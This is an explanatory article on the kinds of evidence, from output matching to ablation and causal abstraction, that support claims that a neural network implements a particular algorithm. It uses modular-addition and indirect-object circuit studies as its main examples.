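# What evidence shows that a neural network implements a claimed algorithm

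## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers that training has adjusted, rather than instructions that a person wrote. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms that people can understand, and repeat the common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled program.

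Researchers often conclude that a network "implements" an algorithm, but they rely on different kinds of evidence. Some compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's, some delete parts of the network or overwrite its internal values, and a few prove theorems from its weights. How good this evidence is depends on what "implements" means, and the word has more than one meaning.

### Functions and algorithms

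A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products, and usually applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the layers also contain attention heads, which move information between token positions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) presents one view of networks, in which the weights implement an algorithm that transforms the activations step by step, and different parts of the network learn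 different steps.

A function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a procedure for computing that output from the input. Many algorithms can usually compute the same function. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that receives three whole numbers and returns x + y + z. One algorithm computes P = x + y and then adds z. Another computes Q = y + z and then adds x. Given 1, 2 and 3, the first computes P = 3 and the second computes Q = 5, but both return 6. The grouping of additions never changes a sum, so the two algorithms agree on every input, and no test of inputs and outputs alone can distinguish them.

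The network might also add x and z first, or add all three numbers at once. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) points out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always insert useless steps.

To compare an algorithm with a network, researchers usually draw the algorithm as a graph. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) defines a task as a function from inputs to outputs, and an algorithm as a graph with input nodes, output nodes and inner nodes for the intermediate variables. In the P algorithm, arrows run from x and y to P, and from P and z to the output. In the Q algorithm, they run from y and z to Q, and from x and Q to the output. Each node has a rule for computing its value from the nodes that point to it, and running the algorithm means computing the nodes' values in order.

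The graph also determines what would happen if someone set an inner node by hand. If z = 3 and P is set to 9, the P algorithm returns 12, whatever x and y are. The Q algorithm has no P node, so an experimenter who can overwrite a network's stored values can use this difference to tell the two algorithms apart.

### Matching a network's states to variables

A trained network's units are not labeled with the algorithm's variables, so researchers have to supply an alignment map, a rule specifying which network states count as which values of those variables. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits an explanation into a "what", which is the algorithm, and a "where". The "where" consists of a circuit (a subset of the network's units and connections) and a map from the circuit's activations to the algorithm's variables.

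They also state a condition that a good map should meet, which they call consistency. If we read x and y from the places that hold them and add them, as the algorithm would, the sum must match the value we get by letting the network run on and reading the place that is supposed to hold P. The same must be true for every other variable in the graph.

A variable in an algorithm can correspond to several units in a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. It judges whether the first pair and the second pair show the same relation, meaning that the two inputs are equal in both pairs or different in both pairs. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the first two inputs are equal. In the network, one hidden unit computes x₁ − x₂ and another computes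 x₂ − x₁, with negative results replaced by zero. If the inputs are equal, both units are 0. If they differ, one unit is 1, and which one depends on the order. Either unit alone can be 0 whether or not the inputs are equal, so the map has to cover both.

Trained networks tend to spread information more widely than this. On the same task, researchers could not match that algorithm's variables to sets of units in a trained network, but could match them after rotating the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations.

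Evidence that a network implements an algorithm must also show that the network uses the values the algorithm computes, not only that they can be read from its activations. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe for x + y shows that the activations contain that information, but the network could produce it as a by-product and get its answer some other way. Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by design, plays no part in producing the output.

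### Five claims

Saying that a network implements the P algorithm can mean any of five things, and much confusion comes from giving evidence for one while claiming another.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Function claim | The network gives the same outputs as the algorithm on stated inputs. | For all 1,000 triples of numbers from 1 to 10, the network returns x + y + z. |
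| Component claim | A named set of parts does the work for a stated behaviour. | These attention heads and those hidden units produce the sum. |
| Variable claim | A named place in the network holds the value of a named intermediate variable, and later computation uses it. | This group of hidden units holds x + y, and the answer depends on it. |
| Algorithm claim | The network computes its outputs by the algorithm's steps, with every intermediate variable accounted for. | The network forms P from x and y, keeps z until it is needed, and adds the two. |
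| Uniqueness claim | No rival algorithm describes the network's computation equally well. | The Q algorithm, and every other rival, fits the network less well than the P algorithm. |

If an algorithm claim holds exactly, it implies the function claim for the same inputs and a variable claim for each intermediate variable. It also implies a loose component claim, that the places holding the variables compute the function together with whatever lies between them. What lies between them can be a large part of the network. In the small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built, an entire hidden layer sits between the two comparisons and the output, and no variable of the algorithm corresponds to it.

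These implications do not hold in reverse. A function claim does not constrain how the network computes its output. A component claim may correctly identify the heads that matter without establishing whether they compute x + y or y + z. It does not imply the function claim either, since the same heads may produce wrong answers. A variable claim can be true of a network that computes x + y and uses it, but then adds z incorrectly.

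Uniqueness needs separate treatment, because it is a comparison. The best of several poor descriptions is still a poor description, so a uniqueness claim alone does not establish the algorithm claim. The algorithm claim does not establish uniqueness either. Imagine a network that holds x, y and z in three separate units and adds them all in the next layer. Treat the x and y units together as the place for P, and the P algorithm fits perfectly. Treat the y and z units together as the place for Q, and the Q algorithm fits perfectly as well. (Philosophers have gone much further and argued that, with no limits on the map, any system implements any computation.)

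Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in where they locate it. P and Q are incompatible by this test. "It adds three numbers" is compatible with "it adds x and y first" because it is just a coarser description.

Evidence can establish a function claim about a language model without establishing an algorithm claim. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a twelve-layer model from OpenAI, until it correctly answered every sum x + y + z of three numbers from 1 to 10. The function claim therefore holds without exception. They then tested whether the model's internal states at each layer behaved as x + y, y + z or x + z. The three numbers remained separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. In between, x + y fitted better than the other two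 pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and z is not yet available when it processes y. But even x + y fitted only partly. This evidence supports, at most, a variable claim for some of the inputs, which is not enough to establish the algorithm claim that "GPT-2 adds the first two numbers and then the third."

One hypothesis in that experiment did get a perfect score at every layer, but its only inner variable is the total itself. The researchers call this model trivial because it doesn't describe how the total is computed. A high fit score is weak evidence until we know how much of the computation the hypothesis specifies.

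### Levels of analysis and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists faced the same problem with brains decades earlier. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the procedure it uses to turn one into the other. The implementational level covers the physical machinery. For a neural network, function claims belong to the computational level, and variable and algorithm claims belong to the algorithmic level. Component claims belong to the implementational level if units and weights count as hardware.

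In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who worked with a similar set of levels, illustrates them with a pocket calculator. If the printing is faint, the explanation lies in the electronics. But if the calculator takes longer to compute the logarithms of large numbers than of small ones, while all additions take the same time, the explanation lies in its method. Pylyshyn also warned against treating a successful imitation as an explanation. Computers do arithmetic in binary, using operations that no schoolchild learns, so a machine that gives the same answers as a person may reveal nothing about how the person got them.

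This leads to a stricter demand called strong equivalence, which is closely associated with Pylyshyn's 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. The philosopher Buller defines it precisely in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*. Two procedures are weakly equivalent if they return the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if, in addition, each intermediate state of one has exactly one counterpart in the other, and every step between states in one matches a step between the counterparts.

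The P and Q algorithms are weakly equivalent but fail the stronger test. For the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3), the P algorithm reaches the same intermediate state both times, with P = 3 and z = 3 still to add. The Q algorithm reaches two different states, one with Q = 5 and the other with Q = 4. The single P state would therefore have to correspond to two Q states.

Whether such differences matter was itself in dispute. Buller discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126 for the inputs 1 to 6. One hypothesis is that it computes (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n. Another is that it computes the same product but finishes by adding 2n − n. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as genuine explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about the states the computer goes through, so they cannot both be true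 of it. That seems right for anyone making an algorithm claim, though Flanagan's tolerance does no harm to a function claim. (The example also shows why a function claim must state its inputs. After five of them, "return n" fits just as well.)

Preferring the simpler procedure does not establish which one a network implements. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, in which people saw a list of up to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. Their response times grew with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position in it. This suggests that people scan the whole list even after finding a match. An efficient designer would not have chosen that procedure, and trained networks may use inefficient procedures too.

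Sternberg had to infer the procedure from timing because he could not observe it directly. Network researchers can record and change every activation, and Geiger, Harding and Icard treat this access as a reason to revisit the old questions on networks. Researchers still have to decide what counts as a step, however. *Implementing Architectures*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter on cognitive science, explains that a system's algorithms are built from primitive operations supplied by its functional architecture. A hidden unit with a weight of 1 on each of three inputs adds all three in a single operation. If that operation is a primitive, it makes no sense to ask whether the unit computed P or Q first.

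### Why "the same algorithm" has no sharp definition

Computer science has not settled what a step is or when two procedures count as the same. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise relation that holds between two programs when they express the same algorithm, not merely when they compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such relation exists.

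The main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder, which can replace many subtractions with one step. The two versions differ in speed and intermediate states, but most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm. A third version replaces the remainder with the distance to the nearest multiple. It is also called the Euclidean algorithm, even though on some inputs it shares no intermediate state with the modern version. Strong equivalence would count all three as different algorithms, so it is stricter than ordinary usage.

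Two algorithms that differ at one level of description can also be the same at another. On a Turing machine, a very simple theoretical computer, the natural way to divide numbers written as tally marks is by repeated subtraction, so the first two versions of Euclid's method become the same program. Describing a network only by its weights and activations can have a similar effect.

Whether two procedures count as the same algorithm also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one program feeds its output to another. The computer can store the intermediate result in full, which is fast but takes memory, or rerun the first program each time the second needs another character, which is slow but takes very little memory. Someone short of memory will regard these as different algorithms, while someone with time and memory to spare may regard the difference as an implementation detail.

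The strongest argument against Shore's hope concerns chains of small changes. One of the three mathematicians sorts exam papers by dealing them into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and then merging the piles. This procedure is mergesort if each pile holds one paper, and insertion sort, a different standard algorithm, if there is only one pile. Slightly changing the size of the piles hardly seems to make a new algorithm, yet enough slight changes turn one of these algorithms into the other. An equivalence relation doesn't allow this, because if A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A must be the same as C.

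Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* describes a range of standards for when two programs implement the same algorithm. At one extreme every program is its own algorithm, and at the other any two programs that compute the same function implement the same one. The interesting standards lie between these extremes, and Yanofsky concedes that choosing among them is subjective.

Claims about algorithms are still meaningful when the boundaries between algorithms are vague. Mergesort and insertion sort are different algorithms even though a chain connects them, and P and Q also differ once a step is defined as the addition of two numbers. Anyone who claims that a network implements an algorithm therefore needs to state the level of detail: which inputs, variables and steps the claim covers, and what kind of alignment map it allows.

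A claim at one level of detail also leaves the finer levels open. If we know that a network computes x + y before adding z, we still don't know how it adds x to y. The method can be surprising. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. It turned out to use a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves.

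Researchers disagree about what evidence such a claim needs. The most permissive view requires only that the network's outputs match the algorithm's on the inputs of interest. Others want to know which parts of the network the output depends on, and test this by ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Supporters of causal abstraction require that changing a variable in the algorithm and changing the corresponding part of the network have matching effects. A standard borrowed from compiler verification requires the algorithm and the network to correspond at every step of the computation. Advocates of compact proofs want an explanation to yield a proof that bounds the network's performance and is shorter than checking every input. Some researchers set no single standard and ask only that the evidence be strong enough to support the claim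 as worded.

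## The view that matching the outputs is enough

Comparing outputs can be a demanding test of an explanation. Suppose a researcher writes a program from their explanation of a network alone, without copying the network's weights, and runs both on inputs that weren't used to form the explanation. A sceptic then picks more inputs, trying to make the two disagree. An explanation that is too vague fails because nobody can turn it into a program, and a single disagreement can show that a precise explanation is wrong. People who dispute what counts as a step or an intermediate variable can also still agree on whether two outputs are equal.

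The test is this strong only under two conditions. The program must be much simpler than the network, since a table listing the network's answer to every input would also pass. It must also reproduce the network's mistakes, not just solve the task. If a network solves its task perfectly, every correct program for the task matches it, so we learn very little from comparing answers.

### Writing the program

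An early example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google with a small family of hidden units that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights how earlier layers build these curve detectors. Simple edge filters combine into lines, and lines and short arcs combine into longer curves. The researchers then set the weights of an empty network by hand to follow the same steps, and compared its curve detectors with the natural ones on synthetic curves. The activations roughly agreed across a range of radii and orientations, but the hand-made version lacked the original's robustness to color and texture. The match supports a function claim about these units for plain synthetic curves, but probably not for curves in photographs.

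In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) derive the program from the network automatically. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror what a transformer's layers can do. In their version, a program starts with two variables, the token at each position and the position itself. A "select" operation scores how strongly each position should draw on itself and each earlier position, and "aggregate" takes the resulting weighted average. Other operations transform the values at each position separately and turn the results into a score for every possible next token.

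The first stage of the method translates the network into a program, with a variable for every path that information can take through the network. Huang and colleagues prove that this program computes the same outputs as the network, assuming that a fixed linear operation can replace each layer normalization, a rescaling step that varies with the input. The program is unreadable because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, it has 16,201,616 lines.

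The second stage simplifies the program. It uses an optimizer to remove pieces that barely affect the output, and it replaces learned tables of numbers with simple rules, such as "select tokens equal to this one", where this preserves the behavior. In the example, the three remaining lines count how often each character has appeared and use the counts as the scores.

Huang and colleagues accept a program if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They trained small GPT-2-style models on inputs shorter than 50 tokens, then tested them on inputs of 51 to 150 tokens. Models handled the longer inputs on eight algorithmic tasks, such as copying and sorting, and the method recovered a program for all eight. It failed on three other algorithmic tasks, where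 no model handled the longer inputs. The remaining tasks involved formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Models handled longer strings in 14 of these languages, and the method succeeded on nine of them. It failed on all three languages where models did not handle longer strings.

Some of the recovered programs are easy to follow. One is for a language of opening and closing brackets nested at most four deep. The program computes the proportions of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers so far. Since there is always exactly one start marker, its proportion serves as a unit for measuring the other two. The program then allows another opening bracket if fewer than four are open, a closing bracket if at least one is open, and the end of the string if none is. A reader can use this program to predict how the network will treat a new string.

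A 90% match supports only the claim that the program approximates the network's function, since the two may differ on one input in ten. Huang and colleagues also drew their test inputs at random, from the same range of lengths that they used for pruning, and did not search for inputs on which the program and the network disagree. Because the programs come from the network's own weights, they are better evidence about its method than a program written from scratch would be. But the pruning keeps whatever preserves the outputs, and changing how strongly it favors short programs can change the resulting program, though the programs are often similar.

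The failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that cannot handle longer inputs probably contains no short program, and the results are consistent with this. But the method can also fail because of its own assumptions. It recovered programs for brackets nested two, four and twelve deep, but not three, because the layer normalization in that model did not behave as the method assumed. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model reduces to a simple RASP program, but think one might contain such programs for particular tasks.

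### When the inputs change

Outputs that match on familiar inputs may not match on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how far the match extends. They trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the second attention layer, where the model looks up the bracket that needs closing, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

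One simplification kept only the main directions of variation in the vectors that this layer compares. With as few as four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model differed from it considerably. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the network had learned. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the network needs for new patterns.

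Another simplified version of the model put all of its attention on the highest-scoring token, whereas the original spreads its attention over several. The simplified version matched the original well on every test set except the one with deeper nesting. On that set, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified version was right slightly more often.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap involved an attention head that appears to help the model repeat a name from earlier in the code. When they simplified that head, the simplified model's predictions for repeated words matched the original model's 75% of the time on Java, but as little as 61% on the other languages. They found no noticeable gap on Java code with deeper nesting.

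Friedman and colleagues discovered these errors in the simplified models by comparing outputs, so a defender of output matching can fairly reply that the test worked. But comparing outputs can reveal errors only on the kinds of new input that someone has thought to try, and here the researchers knew the rules of the bracket language well enough to construct such inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

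Better test inputs cannot distinguish two algorithms that give the same output on every input, as P and Q do. The best-studied case is modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 12, then 10 + 3 = 1, as on a clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and after training on 30% of them the network was almost perfect on the rest. They concluded that it adds by rotation, using an algorithm that other researchers later named the clock:

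1. Place each number on a circle. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. Add the two angles. The identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), with a similar one for the sine, gives the point for a + b. This step multiplies values that come from a by values that come from b.
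3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

One circle gives a very narrow margin, because some wrong answer always lies 1/113 of a turn from the right one and scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies and added up the scores. A wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another, so only the right answer scores highly on all five.

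To compare this formula with the outputs, Nanda and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the five cosines to all of the network's roughly 1.4 million scores. The fit explained 95% of the variance. Replacing the real scores with the fitted ones cut the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) to about a fifth of its value, which means the formula omits something that makes the real network slightly worse. Their evidence also included the hidden units inside the network. Of the 512 units, 433 followed formulas built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and substituting those formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

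Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a similar network can reach the same answers in a different way. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which can multiply values from the two inputs. In the other, they fixed the attention so that the attention layer could only add the inputs' vectors. Both networks reached perfect accuracy.

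The fixed-attention network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the midpoint between two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 11 and 2, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. Their midpoints all fall on one straight line through the center, at different distances from it. Measured clockwise from 12, the first two midpoints are at 15° and the third is on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the direction of 1 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, which is why Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza algorithm. Finding the right slices requires absolute values, which hidden units can compute easily, but it doesn't require multiplying the two inputs together.

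For a single circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the center. It does not depend on c, so it scales all the scores equally without changing which answer scores highest. The exception is a pair directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 on a clock face, because their midpoint is the center and the factor is zero. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, and using several circles helps with pairs that are nearly opposite.

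Comparing final answers therefore cannot distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, or either of them from a one-line program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder. Zhong and colleagues used finer measurements.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' vectors. The pizza algorithm predicts 100%, and the clock predicts less. | 33.36% | 99.37% |
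| Distance irrelevance: how little the correct answer's score depends on a − b, from 0 to 1. The pizza algorithm typically gives less than 0.4, and the clock more. | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%.

Distance irrelevance can be computed from the network's output scores alone. The full set of scores can therefore distinguish the two algorithms, although the highest-scoring answers cannot. How much output matching can establish thus depends on which of these we count as the output.

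Even a network's output scores do not determine the steps it used to compute them. Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by the pattern in its scores, not by the circuit that produces them, so "pizza" names a group of computations with similar outputs. The circuits they saw in trained networks were more complicated than their worked example of the algorithm. Clock and pizza are also not the only possibilities. When they varied the width and attention of one-layer networks, only about a third of those with perfect accuracy met their criterion for storing numbers on circles.

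### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued that the clock and the pizza are both versions of a single algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. This theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

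Exact remainders of this kind don't help with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which the hidden units for each frequency respond when the answer lies in a certain neighborhood on that frequency's circle. Only one answer fits when several frequencies are combined. They prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern, whether they had ordinary attention, fixed attention or no attention.

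This proposal is compatible with the earlier findings because it describes the same networks more coarsely. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search strategy that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" might compute the algorithm's parts.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, largely the same group (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then made the stronger claim that networks with ordinary and fixed attention learn the same algorithm, and that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice." They downloaded the two kinds of trained model that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined what reaches the hidden units after the attention layer. If attention had already added the angles, these values would form a circle. In both models they formed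 a filled disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance. They also prove that a circle cannot arise at this stage if each hidden unit receives a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, with the two inputs treated symmetrically. Their measurements across many trained networks support that assumption.

This is good evidence against the claim that attention completes the addition of angles. It is weaker evidence that the two networks use the same algorithm throughout, because later steps could still process the hidden units' inputs differently, and the difference in distance irrelevance still needs an explanation. Some researchers also still use the older account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) says that networks that learn modular addition compose rotations on a circle, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) says that the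 network of Nanda and colleagues uses the clock algorithm.

Both sides agree on what the networks output but disagree about the intermediate values, so another perfect score on the addition task would not help settle the dispute.

### When a function claim is all a user needs

Output matching supports a function claim for the inputs tested, and sometimes that is all a user needs. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers, or to replace the network with a short, fast program, doesn't need to know how the network computes them, provided the inputs will be of the same kinds as those tested. If every input can be tested, as with the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, there are no unfamiliar inputs to worry about.

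A claim about which function a network computes is no longer enough once someone plans to change the network. Zhong and colleagues studied two networks, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention, that gave identical answers to every question. When they reduced the stored number vectors in both networks to the three most prominent circles, the network with ordinary attention still answered every pair correctly, while the accuracy of the fixed-attention network fell to 91.4%.

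## The view that removing parts shows which ones do the work

Anyone who plans to change a network needs to know which parts a behavior depends on. The direct way to find out is ablation, which means disabling a part and running the network again to see what changes. Neuroscientists have long reasoned this way about brain damage, and some interpretability researchers regard ablation as the best evidence available.

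The main attraction of ablation is that it gives causal evidence. A probe can find information that a network never uses, but if overwriting an activation changes the answer, something later in the network was using that activation. Each test needs only another run of the network, and nobody has to guess an algorithm first, so the method works even on models whose algorithms no one can write down. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts.

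### What to put in a part's place

Later layers still need an input from the missing part, so the experimenter has to supply one. Zero ablation supplies zeros, which is simple but arbitrary. If an activation normally stays near 5, later layers may depend on that value, and a zero will disrupt them even if the part carries no information. Mean ablation supplies the part's average activation over a reference set of inputs. Resampling ablation supplies the part's activation on some other input.

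Mean and resampling ablation remove only what varies across the reference inputs. If the next word in every reference sentence should be a name, these ablations remove information about which name it is but preserve the information that it is a name.

The experimenter also chooses what to ablate. If the proposed circuit is necessary, ablating it should impair the behavior. To test whether the circuit is sufficient, the experimenter ablates everything else and checks that the behavior remains. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if two parts do the same job, each may be sufficient, but neither is necessary.

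### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, set the pattern for studies of language models. They studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer here is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

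Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They located this procedure in 26 attention heads. Three groups of heads carry out its main steps:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
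- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Other heads support these, stand in for them, or lower the score of the right answer. The researchers found the circuit by working backward from the output. At each step they replaced what one head sends to another with its value from a sentence about three unrelated people, and looked for a large drop in the logit difference.

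They then tested the whole circuit with mean ablation, averaging over sentences that had the same template but three different names. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) the average when only the circuit C runs normally and averages replace the other heads. They set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.
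- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small. In other words, the same damage should affect the circuit and the model equally. If the model contains two copies of a mechanism and the circuit includes only one, removing that copy ruins the circuit but not the model.
- **Minimality:** for every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well makes a clear difference. Every head passed, though the smallest effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

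The circuit looked complete when the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. But when they searched for damaging subsets, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09 for some, or 87% of the model's entire score. Parts of the model outside the circuit could evidently produce much of that score.

A simpler circuit, without the stand-ins or the opposing heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1. It scores better than the fuller circuit on faithfulness alone, although it leaves out heads known to affect the answer. The study's claim about components also covers only attention heads. The researchers left the layers of hidden units running throughout, and the model cannot do the task if all of these layers except the first are ablated.

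The account did lead to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas with an extra mention of John the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

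### How the score depends on the method

The 87% score depends on the test as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the evaluation with small changes that other researchers might reasonably have made. The score rose substantially when they ablated individual connections between parts instead of whole parts. It fell when they used resampling instead of mean ablation, and when they ablated at every word position instead of only the positions that the circuit leaves out. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%.

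The score also depends on whether averaging over sentences comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Calculating percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating percentages first. They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score even if it disagrees with the model on many sentences.

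Some of these choices have right answers. For example, if a circuit consists of connections, the test should ablate connections. Other choices change what the test measures. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose workings were known because researchers had compiled it from a program. At each position in a string, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries each character's position to an attention head, and this information is the same for every string of a given length. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the model fails.

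Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out positions is part of the task. An earlier comparison scored three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit obtained by zero ablation, even though the methods used or approximated resampling, and found them all imperfect. All three were perfect when scored against the circuit obtained by resampling. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

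Component claims are therefore relative, but they can still be definite. Mean ablation is a suitable test of the claim that these heads choose between the two names, given that a name comes next, but the claim that they complete the sentence needs a harsher test.

### Circuits as hypotheses

A score of 87% also raises the question of how high is high enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced such scores with statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails. Three of them are strict:

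- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

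These tests covered six published circuits, two of them from compiled transformers with known programs. The other four include the induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

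| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy transformer) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy transformer) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object circuit could lose about 20% of its connections, and the greater-than circuit about 50%, with little effect on faithfulness.

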